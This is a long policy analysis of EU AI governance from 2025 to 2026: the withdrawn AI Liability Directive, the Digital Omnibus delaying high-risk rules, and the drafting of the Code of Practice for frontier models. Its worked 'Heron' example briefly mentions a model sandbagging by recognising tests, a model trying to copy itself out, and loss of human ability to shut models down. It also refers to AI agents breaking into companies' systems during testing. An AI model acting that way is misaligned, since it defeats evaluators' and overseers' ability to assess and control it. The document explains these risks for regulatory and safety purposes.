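The Commission adopted its work programme on the same day that Vance attacked European regulation in Paris, which made it easy to connect the two. Frattone thought American opposition might have influenced the withdrawal. In October 2026 the Dutch Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak told the Commission to stop scrapping rules to please Trump.

Vance's speech is a poor explanation for the withdrawal. A work programme sets out a year of legislation for the whole Commission, and officials would hardly have added an item to its annex within hours of hearing a foreign politician speak. Vance also did not attack the liability proposal by name. Officials may have anticipated American complaints, since Trump had been in office for three weeks, but they already had sufficient reason to withdraw the proposal. EU governments had shown little interest in it for over two years,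 since well before Trump's return.

The Commission has kept to this explanation. A week after the announcement, an official in its justice department told MEPs that the main reason was the difficulty of the file. In *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, Soares (2026) reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela gave the same explanation in the Parliament in October 2026, blaming "big reluctance by the Council". Outside accounts largely support him. The law firm Covington reported strong opposition from a coalition of countries and prominent EPP lawmakers.

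But that doesn't explain why the Commission gave up in February 2025. Work on the directive was moving faster than it had for years: the Council had a chair who wanted to work on it, and the Parliament had just begun to consult. Neither institution had adopted a position, so "no foreseeable agreement" was a prediction, and by publishing it the Commission made agreement even less likely. In the same work programme, the Commission promised to reduce burdens on companies. Voss told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the likely explanation was pressure from technology companies that feared being held accountable. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body, welcomed the decision, though this doesn't show that lobbying caused it.

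The competitiveness turn probably determined when the directive was withdrawn, and possibly whether it was withdrawn at all, since the Commission might otherwise have let Voss finish his report. It is much less likely to have deprived the EU of a working law. Voss's support was conditional. Stieffatre reports in *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* that Voss said lawmakers would consider dropping the directive if they could not make it useful to companies, consumers or member states. Even if the Parliament had voted on schedule in early 2026 and the Council had agreed at once, no victim could have used the directive before 2028, because governments would have had two years to pass national laws, and those laws would have covered only damage that occurred afterwards.

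### Liability as a reason to be careful

As written, the proposal would have done little to control frontier AI. Its disclosure rule covered only high-risk systems, and a frontier model does not count as high-risk merely because it is powerful. The proposal created no new safety duties and gave nobody the power to stop a dangerous release. Victims would also have had to prove fault, and after a disaster such as an epidemic started with a model's help, they might not even have been able to show that the model had played a part.

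The case for liability as a safety measure is that companies expecting to pay for harm have a reason to prevent it. The Commission itself made this argument in 2022, calling safety and liability two sides of the same coin. Frattone argued that the AI Act's penalties might not be enough to make companies innovate responsibly, and that the prospect of paying damages would encourage them to comply.

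Suppose a precaution costs a developer €1 million and reduces the chance of a €500 million accident from 2% to 1%. It is therefore worth €5 million to society. If victims win compensation only one time in ten, the precaution saves the developer an expected €0.5 million, so a developer that looks only at its own costs will not pay for it. If they win half the time, it saves an expected €2.5 million and is worth paying for. Rules that make harm easier to prove raise victims' chances of compensation, so they can change what a developer does before an accident happens.

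Unlike the AI Act's supervision, private lawsuits do not depend on the Commission's willingness to act. If trade threats or the wish to attract investment made the AI Office reluctant to fine a developer, victims could still sue.

The argument for liability is weaker for the largest harms. A company cannot pay out more than it owns, so beyond that point a bigger disaster costs it no more. Compulsory insurance could help, because insurers would have their own reasons to check a developer's precautions. But the Commission had put off the question of insurance until the five-year review, which on Voss's timetable would have come in about 2033. Liability is more promising for serious but not catastrophic harms, such as a break-in by an AI agent, where the victims are identifiable and a large company could afford the damages.

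For such harms, too, the 2022 text would have improved victims' chances only modestly, because the developers of most frontier systems would have faced the weaker rule. The revised Product Liability Directive may do more where people are injured. It does not reduce a manufacturer's liability when a third party contributed to the damage, so a developer whose model lacked the safeguards people are entitled to expect might have to compensate someone injured by a criminal who used the model. No court has yet had to decide how far this liability extends.

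Not everyone thinks the withdrawal changed much. Peter Craddock, a lawyer, told the IAPP that victims could still sue under national law and that the differences between countries usually had little effect on the outcome. But a study for the Parliament in July 2025 concluded that neither the withdrawn directive nor the product liability law dealt adequately with high-risk AI. According to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high-risk AI systems*, the study's main recommendation was a separate strict liability law. That law too would have been for high-risk systems, so it would not have covered frontier models as such.

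The greater loss for frontier safety was the chance to amend the proposal, which was already before the Parliament, into the law on general-purpose models that the research service recommended. That chance was small, because the broader law would have needed support from governments that were unenthusiastic about the narrower version.

### New calls for liability rules in 2026

The question of liability returned in the autumn of 2026, after AI agents had broken into real companies' systems during tests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported on 6 October that the Commission was already facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of its AI Act enforcement. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks. In an interview in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), he said that MEPs including Voss, Benifei and van Sparrentak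 saw gaps in the law because it did not fully protect individuals or European businesses when a large developer's experiment harmed them. Commissioner Virkkunen maintained that the AI Act was enough to deal with autonomous agents.

The disagreement became public in a parliamentary debate on 22 October, when Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal a big mistake and asked the Commission to bring the directive back. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Van Sparrentak wanted a liability act that also covered the testing and development of AI. Her proposal would apply more directly to the furniture maker's case than the 2022 text, which had no special rule for systems that a lab was still testing.

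In the debate, Voss instead proposed an international inspection regime modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with compulsory testing before release, incident notification and liability requirements. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has also floated a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

Síkela replied that the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive already covered certain aspects of liability. Benifei had addressed this point a few days earlier, arguing that fines under the AI Act punish companies but do not compensate their victims. Arba Kokalari, the Swedish EPP member who had helped lead the Parliament's work on the Digital Omnibus, said Europe already had a full rulebook and accused the Socialists and Greens of living on a different planet while European developers fell behind.

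As of mid-2026 the Commission had not proposed a replacement, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in Austria*. MEPs can only ask the Commission for one, as the Parliament did in 2020, and this time the Parliament's largest group, to which Voss belongs, opposes the idea.

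## The delay of the AI Act's high-risk rules

The Commission could withdraw the AI Liability Directive on its own because it was still a proposal. The high-risk rules were already law, so delaying them required a second law approved by the Parliament and the Council. Companies campaigned for one from the summer of 2025 under the slogan "stop the clock". They got most of what they wanted on high-risk AI systems, but the rules for general-purpose models kept their original dates.

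### The letters of July 2025

On 3 July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies published a letter asking von der Leyen for a "two-year clock-stop" on the AI Act. *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) lists ASML (a Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines), Philips, Siemens and Mistral among the signatories. *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (The Sun Malaysia) gives the number of companies as 46 and also names Airbus, Lufthansa and Mercedes-Benz. According to Verdict (2025), the EU AI Champions Initiative, which had pledged €150 billion at the Paris summit, organised the letter.

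Most of these companies use AI or build it into their products, so the high-risk rules worried them more than the duties on large models, but they asked for a pause on both. The passage of their letter that the law firm Pinsent Masons reprinted covers high-risk systems, whose rules were due in August 2026, and general-purpose models, whose duties were due to start 30 days after the letter appeared. Mistral, which trains general-purpose models, had a direct interest in delaying those duties. The two-year pause would have delayed Article 55 until August 2027. If enforcement had also moved by two years, the AI Office could not have fined a frontier developer before August 2028.

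The executives complained that guidelines and standards were unfinished. They wanted to use the two years to comply with the law and also to change it, through "further simplification of the new rules". They argued that a pause would show investors that Europe was serious about competitiveness.

More than 30 start-up founders and investors called for a delay in a separate letter, Verdict reported. Citizen Digital's *EU sticks with timeline for Artificial Intelligence rules* lists Alphabet and Meta among the American companies that also urged a delay. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Help Europe Lead in AI*, a joint letter on behalf of smaller technology firms, argued more narrowly that most standards were late and would not be ready when the high-risk rules took effect. Later that month, privacy and consumer groups opposed any delay, according to Newswav's *Privacy, consumer groups warn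 against delays and backtracking on AI Act*.

### From refusal to proposal

In June 2025 the Commission had said it was open to a pause if the tools that companies needed for compliance were late, according to MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025). The day after the executives' letter, however, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told a press conference, "There is no grace period. There is no pause." Reuters' *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says* (2025) reported that he was also answering several national governments that had asked for a pause. He explained that the law itself set the deadlines.

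The Commission had to keep to the dates until legislators changed them, but Regnier's explanation for this refusal did not rule out a Commission proposal to change them.

Draghi called for a pause that September, though only for the high-risk rules. A few days later, on 22 September, the Commission official Yvo Volman told MEPs that an "overall moratorium" was not on the table, according to Euronews' *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (2025). This did not rule out a partial one. The next day, Bertuzzi's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters* (2025) reported that Virkkunen opposed a delay but insisted that standards had to be ready and national authorities in place. By then the Commission was considering a stop-the-clock proposal for November or December. It is unclear whether Virkkunen changed her mind or lost an argument inside the Commission.

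On 19 November the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would delay the high-risk rules until after the Commission had confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available. The rules would start six months after that confirmation for the listed sensitive uses, such as CV sorting, and 12 months after it for AI in regulated products. If no confirmation came, they would start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

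### The missing standards

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as "an appropriate level of accuracy", do not specify how much is enough. Harmonised standards are supposed to turn such phrases into tests and procedures. Without them, a company has to interpret the requirements itself, and a regulator may disagree.

In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service, they missed their first deadline, in April 2025, and then the August 2025 deadline that the Commission set in June. The first standard, on how AI providers should manage quality, did not appear until October 2026, and the others were still unfinished that month.

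If the original timetable had held, the rules for sensitive uses would have taken effect in August 2026 without any harmonised standards. Many member states were also late in setting up the authorities meant to supervise companies and approve the bodies that inspect products.

### Was the delay forced or chosen?

The standards were late, and the competitiveness turn did not cause this. The standards bodies started work while the Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the AI Act, and their first deadline was less than a year after the final text came out. The small firms' letter and the Commission's statement in June 2025, before the big companies' campaign, both support the official explanation.

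But providers of high-risk systems can show that they meet the Act's requirements without using standards. Of the listed sensitive uses, only the biometric ones can require assessment by an outside body, so a provider of CV-sorting software could have assessed its own product. The Commission could also have written "common specifications", which are substitute technical rules for cases where standards are missing. In the EU's amending regulation, legislators cited the lateness of those specifications and of alternative guidance among their reasons for the delay, so the Commission's own unfinished work was part of the problem.

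Industry also asked for a pause in the duties on general-purpose models, which had no harmonised standards either because the Commission had never requested any. Those duties still started on time. Providers could use the Code of Practice instead of standards, and the AI Office could not fine anyone for the first year. The EU could have phased in the high-risk rules the same way, by applying the duties in August 2026 and holding back the penalties until standards arrived.

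Some relief in August 2026 was hard to avoid, but postponing the duties themselves by 12 to 16 months was a choice. It was an easy one at a time when every rule's cost to companies had to be justified. The comparison also suggests that lobbying alone was not enough, since the Commission kept the original dates where companies had a workable guide to compliance.

### What the regulation changed

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* set the following timetable:

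| Rule | Date under the 2024 Act | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk rules for sensitive uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| National "sandboxes" for supervised testing | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
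| Bans on sexual deepfake tools | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines on providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The later dates also exempt more systems from the rules. Under the 2024 Act, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, and that cut-off has moved with the start date. A company that launches exam-scoring software in November 2027 can keep selling it unchanged without meeting the high-risk requirements, while a rival that launches a month later must meet them. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

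The new bans on tools for sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material make the Act stricter. They cover systems designed to make such content. They also cover general tools, including a frontier lab's chatbot if it generates images, that can foreseeably and reliably produce it, unless the provider has taken reasonable precautions. Users break the law only if they set out to make the material. The ban on images made without consent does not cover cartoons and other unrealistic depictions of adults.

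The new law extends several of the 2024 Act's concessions for small and medium-sized companies to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 employees. These firms can use a simplified form for technical documentation, and their fines cannot exceed the lower of a fixed sum and a percentage of turnover. Small and medium-sized companies can now use a simplified quality management system, which only the very smallest could do before.

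The law also narrows the class of high-risk products. Software that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people. The AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery, with few exceptions. Instead, the Commission must write equivalent safety requirements into the machinery regulation by August 2028. For other products, such as toys, lifts and medical devices, the Commission can waive individual AI Act requirements where existing product law protects people at least as well.

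Late standards do not explain the narrower definition of a safety component or the lower fines, because both changes will remain after the standards are ready. Raposo (2026) thinks the high-risk rules demand too much, but still dismissed the reforms as mostly cosmetic in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*.

### More power for the AI Office

The change most relevant to frontier developers makes the AI Office solely responsible for supervising AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, including systems built by another company in the same group. This covers a chatbot from the lab that trained the underlying model, but national authorities supervise a hiring tool that an unrelated start-up builds on the same model. The AI Office also supervises AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

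National authorities keep responsibility for some sensitive areas even when one company makes both the model and the system. These areas are regulated products, critical infrastructure, the courts, and systems provided by police, border authorities or financial institutions.

For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can demand access and explanations, order companies to keep data, and enter business premises in the EU to copy records and question staff. It can fine companies and charge up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day they fail to comply. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the Office to act, and the Office must reply within four months.

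These inspection powers go further than the Office's powers over the models themselves, which let it demand documents and evaluate a model but not search a company's premises. They are less useful against a lab whose staff and computers are outside the EU. Because of the delay, the Office cannot use them to enforce the high-risk requirements until December 2027, though before then it can use them to enforce the bans and the transparency rules.

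### How the proposal changed in the negotiations

The Parliament and the Council rejected the conditional start. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they preferred fixed dates and chose the latest ones possible under the Commission's proposal. This made planning easier for companies but ruled out an earlier start if the standards arrived quickly. It also weakened the link between the delay and its official reason, since the rules for sensitive uses now take effect on 2 December 2027 whether or not the standards exist.

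The Commission's proposal did not include the ban on sexual deepfake tools. Spain suggested such a ban in the Council, and Belgium, in written comments published by the Council of the EU, supported the aim but did not want it to delay the rest of the law. The legislators also scaled back some of the Commission's concessions to industry. The Commission had proposed dropping the duty to register systems that a provider judges not to be high-risk despite their sensitive use, and replacing companies' duty to train staff in AI with encouragement from governments. The final law keeps both duties in a lighter form. It also gives companies four months, rather than the proposed six, to start marking content from generative systems already on the market.

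The legislators relaxed the rules for products more than the Commission had proposed, adding the transfer of machinery to its own regulation. Disagreement over which products the AI Act should cover delayed a deal that negotiators had expected in late April 2026, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Parliament reported that it approved the compromise by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

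According to the EU's Official Journal, the authoritative source, the EU adopted the law on 29 June 2026, when the Council's decision completed the process. The European Parliamentary Research Service gives 29 May, which is probably a slip for the same day in June. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page from the Slovenian regulator, gives 8 July, the date in the law's title, which is when the presidents of the Parliament and the Council signed it.

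### The chapter on general-purpose models

Readers can check the chapter on general-purpose models article by article in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up version of the Act.

| Article | Subject | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | Which models have systemic risk, including the 10^25 threshold | None |
| 52 | Notifying the Commission and designating models | None |
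| 53 | Duties of all providers of general-purpose models | None |
| 54 | EU representatives of foreign providers | None |
| 55 | Extra duties for models with systemic risk | None |
| 56 | Codes of practice | Paragraph 6 only |

The Digital Omnibus removed the Commission's power under Article 56(6) to approve a code of practice by a formal legal act and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. The Commission now only assesses whether a code is adequate, after consulting the board of national officials that advises on the Act, and publishes its conclusion. The legislators reasoned that a formal act was unnecessary because codes have limited legal effect and do not carry a presumption of compliance.

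This is a small loss for frontier safety. Formal approval could have given the Code more authority, but the Commission can still impose binding common rules if it finds a code inadequate. Articles 53 and 55 still mention an "approved" code, although the approval procedure no longer exists. But the legislators stated in a recital that providers can rely on a code that the Commission has judged adequate.

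Articles 88 to 94, which give the AI Office its powers over model providers, and Article 101, on fines, are also unchanged. So is the August 2027 deadline for models already on the market before August 2025. The executives who wanted a pause for general-purpose models got no changes to the law's text or dates for those models.

### Can the delay still affect frontier safety?

The delay may limit what companies building high-risk systems can learn about the models they get from other developers. Article 25 requires the builder and the model's supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the builder needs. The Digital Omnibus strengthened this duty by explicitly naming AI models and adding fines for breaches, but the article is among the postponed rules. Model developers must still give builders the documentation required by Article 53, so builders mainly lose a right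 to technical access for testing. Such tests might occasionally reveal a dangerous flaw that the developer missed, but their purpose is to make a particular product comply. Few hiring-software companies, for example, will test whether a model can help make a pathogen.

The delay matters more for critical infrastructure. Suppose a water company uses an AI agent built on a frontier model to keep the pressure in its pipes within safe limits. Under Article 55, the model's developer has to consider large-scale risks from the model's use, but the developer doesn't know which valves the agent controls or whether an engineer can override it. The high-risk rules address those questions with requirements for human oversight, record-keeping, robustness and cybersecurity, but they don't apply to the system until December 2027.

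Other law still applies, including EU cybersecurity rules for operators of essential services. The high-risk rules would also have missed some of the danger, because they cover AI intended as a safety component of infrastructure. They probably would not cover an office assistant used for billing that gained access to pump controls. Even so, infrastructure is the clearest case in which postponing rules on applications leaves people less protected if a frontier model fails.

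The exemption for systems launched before the new dates could make that gap last longer. How much longer depends on what counts as a significant change of design. The amending regulation leaves unclear whether switching to a new model counts. If it does, most products built on frontier models will soon lose the exemption, because developers replace those models every few months. A machine with fixed software could remain exempt for its whole working life, but it is unlikely to run on the latest general-purpose model.

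Another worry is the precedent the delay sets. The Commission ruled out a pause in July 2025 but proposed a delay in November, so companies have learned that a firm refusal may not last. They could seek a delay to the model duties too, especially if a European developer finds them expensive. However, legislators left those duties alone during the seven months when the entire AI Act was open for amendment, even though large European companies had already asked to postpone them. This makes the precedent less alarming, but it doesn't rule out a second omnibus.

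Finally, the new law could overstretch the AI Office. Supervising chatbots and platform features takes staff who could otherwise examine frontier models, and the amended Act's promise of "adequate resources" is subject to the normal budget procedure. The delay eases this problem for a while, because the Office will not have to enforce high-risk requirements until December 2027, when it will need enough staff both to do that and to examine frontier models.

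## The Code of Practice for frontier models

The competitiveness turn did not change Article 55 of the AI Act, but most of the detail on how to comply with it is in the Code of Practice. Independent experts wrote the Code between October 2024 and July 2025, while the Commission was launching the Competitiveness Compass, dropping the liability directive and hearing the first calls to pause the Act's deadlines. Companies that wanted lighter rules for frontier models could therefore seek them in the Code without changing the Act.

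### How the experts drafted the Code

The AI Office chose 13 experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. According to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), it selected them for their expertise and independence, including a lack of financial interests. One group dealt with transparency and copyright for providers of general-purpose models in general. The other three wrote the Safety and Security chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk. Matthias Samwald led the work on risk assessment, Yoshua Bengio on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch MEP, on governance inside companies.

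A public consultation received 427 submissions, and about 1,000 participants could then comment on the drafts. The chairs published the first draft in November 2024 and received 354 responses. They published the second in December and received 336. The European Commission had announced the third for the week of 17 February 2025, but it came out in March, and participants had until the end of that month to reply. The chairs then finished the text in private. The AI Act had set a deadline of 2 May, but the final version appeared on 10 July, ten weeks late and 23 days before the duties it explains began to apply.

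The experts wrote the safety chapter on the assumption that only 5 to 15 providers would have models with systemic risk. When they published it, they warned that the computing threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, and asked the Commission to raise it or to limit enforcement to risks at the frontier.

### An imagined model under the Code

Suppose a lab that has signed the Code is training Heron, a model that can write software and carry out long computer tasks on its own. The lab has notified the European Commission because the training will use more than 10^25 operations. The Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets out what the lab has to do next.

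The lab first needs a Safety and Security Framework, a document describing how it manages systemic risk across its models. It must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before Heron's release. It must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. The framework has to define levels of risk, describe the safeguards for each level and explain who is responsible for what. The lab must also estimate when a model will pass the highest risk level that any of its models has reached so far.

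During training, the lab runs quick tests at points it has chosen in advance, for example each time the computation used on Heron doubles. Before release, it carries out a full assessment in which it identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

Every signatory has to assess four risks:

- The model could help someone carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack.
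- People could lose the ability to direct, change or shut down the model.
- The model could enable sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale.
- Someone could use the model to manipulate large populations or important decision-makers.

The lab must also look for other systemic risks, such as major accidents or threats to democratic processes. These count only if they are specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, significantly affect the EU market and can spread widely. The lab writes scenarios for each risk, such as a criminal gang using Heron to break into hospital networks.

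To analyse that risk, the lab studies past attacks, tests Heron and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The tests must show Heron's full capabilities. A model may refuse to attack a network, or perform below its ability because it recognises a test (sandbagging). The testers therefore have to give Heron at least the tools and skill the gang would have, and they should have access to a version with as few safeguards as possible. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Suppose that Heron, with no safeguards, breaks into a poorly defended test network in six attempts out of ten but never into a well-defended one.

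The lab now compares this result with the levels in its framework, which must be measurable and must include at least one that Heron has not reached. Under the lab's own rules, a model that can break into poorly defended networks is acceptable only if safeguards block almost all misuse. The lab must also leave a safety margin, because its tests may have missed something, Heron may improve later, and users may bypass the safeguards. Heron has no safeguards yet, so the lab cannot release it.

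The lab trains Heron to refuse requests for help with attacks, filters what goes in and comes out, and plans to offer the model only to vetted customers at first. It has to test whether these measures hold up against people who try to defeat them. It must also protect Heron's parameters, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. The security has to withstand at least a group comparable to ten professional hackers with several months and €1 million, and guard against insiders, including the model itself if it tries to copy itself out. The Code does not name state-backed hackers, though the lab has to plan for any other attackers it expects. A lab can skip the security measures for a model that is less capable than one anybody can download.

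Evaluators with no financial or management ties to the lab must also test Heron, with two exceptions. The lab doesn't need them if Heron is no more capable or dangerous than an earlier model that counts as safe, either because that model went through the full process or because it was on the market before the Code came out. Heron is the lab's strongest model, so this exception doesn't apply. The lab can also go ahead without outside evaluators if it searched early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then treat the missing tests as an additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

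The lab must send the AI Office a Model Report by the day of the release, explaining why the lab considers the risks acceptable and what would change that judgment. The report must also include the lab's test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and any available reports by the outside evaluators. If the AI Office considers the lab to be acting in good faith, the lab can send a shorter interim report at release and the full one up to 15 business days later. The lab normally has to update the report at least every six months while Heron is among its most capable models on the market.

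After release the lab keeps watching for signs of harm. It gives a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to Heron, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and it cannot normally delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. If Heron contributes to a serious incident, the deadline for the first report depends on the harm:

| Harm | Days to report |
|---|---|
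| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of the model | 5 |
| Death | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights | 15 |

The deadlines run from the day the lab learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved. Suppose it learns on 3 May that a gang got past the filters and used Heron to break into a hospital's records. It must report the breach by 8 May. If a patient died because doctors could not see the records, it must report the death by 13 May. It must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The reporting duty covers a model's whole life, so the lab would probably also have to report an agent that broke into a company's server during testing, as in the furniture maker's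 case.

### How much the lab decides for itself

Heron's lab set the levels it used to judge Heron. It had to justify them to the AI Office, but the Code contains no common limit on how dangerous a model may be. Another lab with the same test results could set its levels higher, release its model without the filters and argue that it had followed the Code. The AI Office could disagree, demand more information or evaluate the model itself, but it would start from the lab's own report. In November 2026 three AI policy groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, sent EU leaders an open letter about this. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that they wanted the EU to check companies' claims about computing power and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations.

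The Code is also weaker on models that a lab never releases. Under the Code, signatories must stop developing or using a model if its risks are unacceptable, and must keep testing throughout development. But the full assessment and the Model Report are due before a model goes on the market. If the lab kept Heron for its own researchers, the lighter tests would continue, but no release date would force the lab to complete the full assessment or the report.

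These choices have advantages because the science of testing AI models changes quickly, and a limit written in 2025 could have been useless by 2026. The Code instead requires signatories to use methods that are at least "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond what providers of such models already accept as best practice. A lab that kept using its 2025 tests would therefore fall short without any change to the text.

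### From the first draft to the final text

The chairs wrote in the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) that the draft was light in detail and that they might add, remove or change any measure. It shows what they first considered and did not commit them to any measure. The table compares the draft with the final text.

| Subject | November 2024 | July 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
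| Outside evaluation before release | "Sufficient" independent testing, for example by the AI Office | Independent evaluators for each systemic risk, with two exceptions | Kept, in more detail |
| Outside evaluation after release | Independent testing "as appropriate" | Free access for evaluators and a limit on delaying their findings | Strengthened |
| List of systemic risks | Six risks | Four risks | Shortened |
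| Discrimination and fundamental rights | Large-scale illegal discrimination on the list | Among the examples to consider when looking for further risks | Weakened |
| Whistleblowers | Reporting channels and protection for staff | Protection only among examples of a healthy risk culture | Weakened |
| Public transparency | Publication of frameworks and model reports, with redactions | Publication of summaries, if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | Weakened |
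| Decision to release | Possible on the basis of a cost-benefit analysis | Only if the lab finds the risks acceptable, with a safety margin | Strengthened |
| Report on the model | Before the decision to release | By the release date, or up to 15 business days later after an interim report | Weakened |
| Incident reports | Without undue delay | Within 2 to 15 days | Strengthened |

One of the two risks removed from the list was the use of models to automate AI research, which could speed up AI development unpredictably. It is now part of loss of control, a risk that the final text describes much more fully. Labs must also tell the AI Office how they use a model to develop others. The chairs narrowed the definition of manipulation too, dropping the first draft's mentions of disinformation, loss of trust in the media and the oversimplification of knowledge.

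The other missing risk is discrimination. According to *Coded for Privileged Access*, Corporate Europe Observatory's report on lobbying, the chairs first divided the list in December 2024 into systemic risks, which labs had to assess, and a weaker category of "additional risks for consideration". Discrimination remained a systemic risk until March 2025, when the chairs moved it to the second category. A lab would then have to examine it only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's advanced capabilities.

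The legal argument for the move is that the AI Act defines systemic risk as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker models can also discriminate. But the law allowed either choice, since one of the Act's recitals mentions harmful bias and discrimination among the things models with systemic risk can cause, and the definition was the same in November 2024, when the chairs put discrimination on the list.

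The chairs also dropped "key performance indicators", measurable signs of whether a lab was meeting each commitment. The first draft had planned several for each measure against a severe risk, and the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* contained some examples. The third draft had none, and the chairs wrote that they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead. This made the Code more flexible but left the AI Office with fewer fixed criteria for judging a lab's work.

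The number of safety commitments fell from 19 in December to 16 in March and 10 in July, mostly because the chairs merged commitments. The drop therefore overstates how much the Code weakened. Outside evaluation, for example, no longer has its own commitment but is part of the rules on testing. Whistleblower protection lost more in the merger, because a lab can now present other evidence of a healthy risk culture instead, though EU whistleblower law still applies to the lab's staff.

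As late as March 2025, the Berlin think tank interface (2025) wrote that mandatory outside assessment before release remained "fiercely contested". When the first draft came out, The Decoder, a technology news site, had noted that the AI Act did not provide for such tests. The chairs kept the requirement, so signatories accept more on this point than the Act spells out.

### The dispute over access

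In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates lobbying, and its German partner LobbyControl accused the Commission of giving technology companies an unfair advantage, citing interviews with insiders and confidential lobby papers. Model developers had attended special workshops with the chairs, and 15 of the companies invited, nearly half, were American. About 350 other organisations had no access to the workshops, and insiders said they never received the minutes the organisers had promised.

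In the general meetings, these organisations had to submit questions in advance through an online tool and vote on them, and could not unmute themselves. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. One participant said the organisers told them then that only minor changes were still possible. Reporters Without Borders left the process. Google, by contrast, had complained to the Commission in January that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers.

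Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, reported that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier denied any "structural favouring" and said that all participants had the same opportunity to take part through the same channels. His second claim is hard to defend. When the European Commission published the third draft, it announced dedicated workshops for model providers and for national officials. It also mentioned plans for workshops with civil society and companies that build on the models, but the model providers had been meeting the chairs since the earlier rounds.

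Developers had some claim to more time with the chairs, because they know how their tests work and a voluntary code is of little use if they refuse to sign it. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain told the campaigners that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, since the AI Act did not require the Commission to include civil society. These arguments would support holding separate technical meetings, but they do not justify withholding the minutes.

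The two groups also objected to the consultants who organised the process for the AI Office. Microsoft had chosen one, Wavestone, to help French companies adopt its AI assistant. Accenture, a partner of several large American developers, had bought another, Intellera. The third was the Centre for European Policy Studies, a think tank whose corporate members included Google, Meta and Microsoft. The consultants prepared meetings and, according to insiders, reviewed or summarised written comments. Christoph Demmke, a professor who has studied conflicts of interest for the Parliament, said such ties were not illegal and were not automatically a conflict of interest, but could be a political problem. In June, the campaigners took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, according to *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025).

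Their best evidence of influence on the text is that Google and Microsoft each asked, in identical words, for large-scale illegal discrimination to become an optional risk, and the third draft made it one. This shows that the two companies coordinated and got what they wanted, but not that they caused the change, because the chairs could have reached the same conclusion from the Act's definition of systemic risk.

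In March 2025, Brando Benifei and other MEPs who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Virkkunen to express "grave concern" that drafts of the code were watering down the Act, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025). On 30 June, ten days before the code was published, Nemitz and Oueslati wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025) that the Commission had given a small number of leading American companies privileged access.

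The chairs of the safety groups answered in a statement that the European Commission published with the final text. They wrote that they had made "difficult trade-offs", worked within legal constraints, and taken in comments from providers, civil society and independent experts. They called the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world. They did not respond to the accusations about access, but described gaps they could not fill themselves, including whistleblower protection.

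### Who signed

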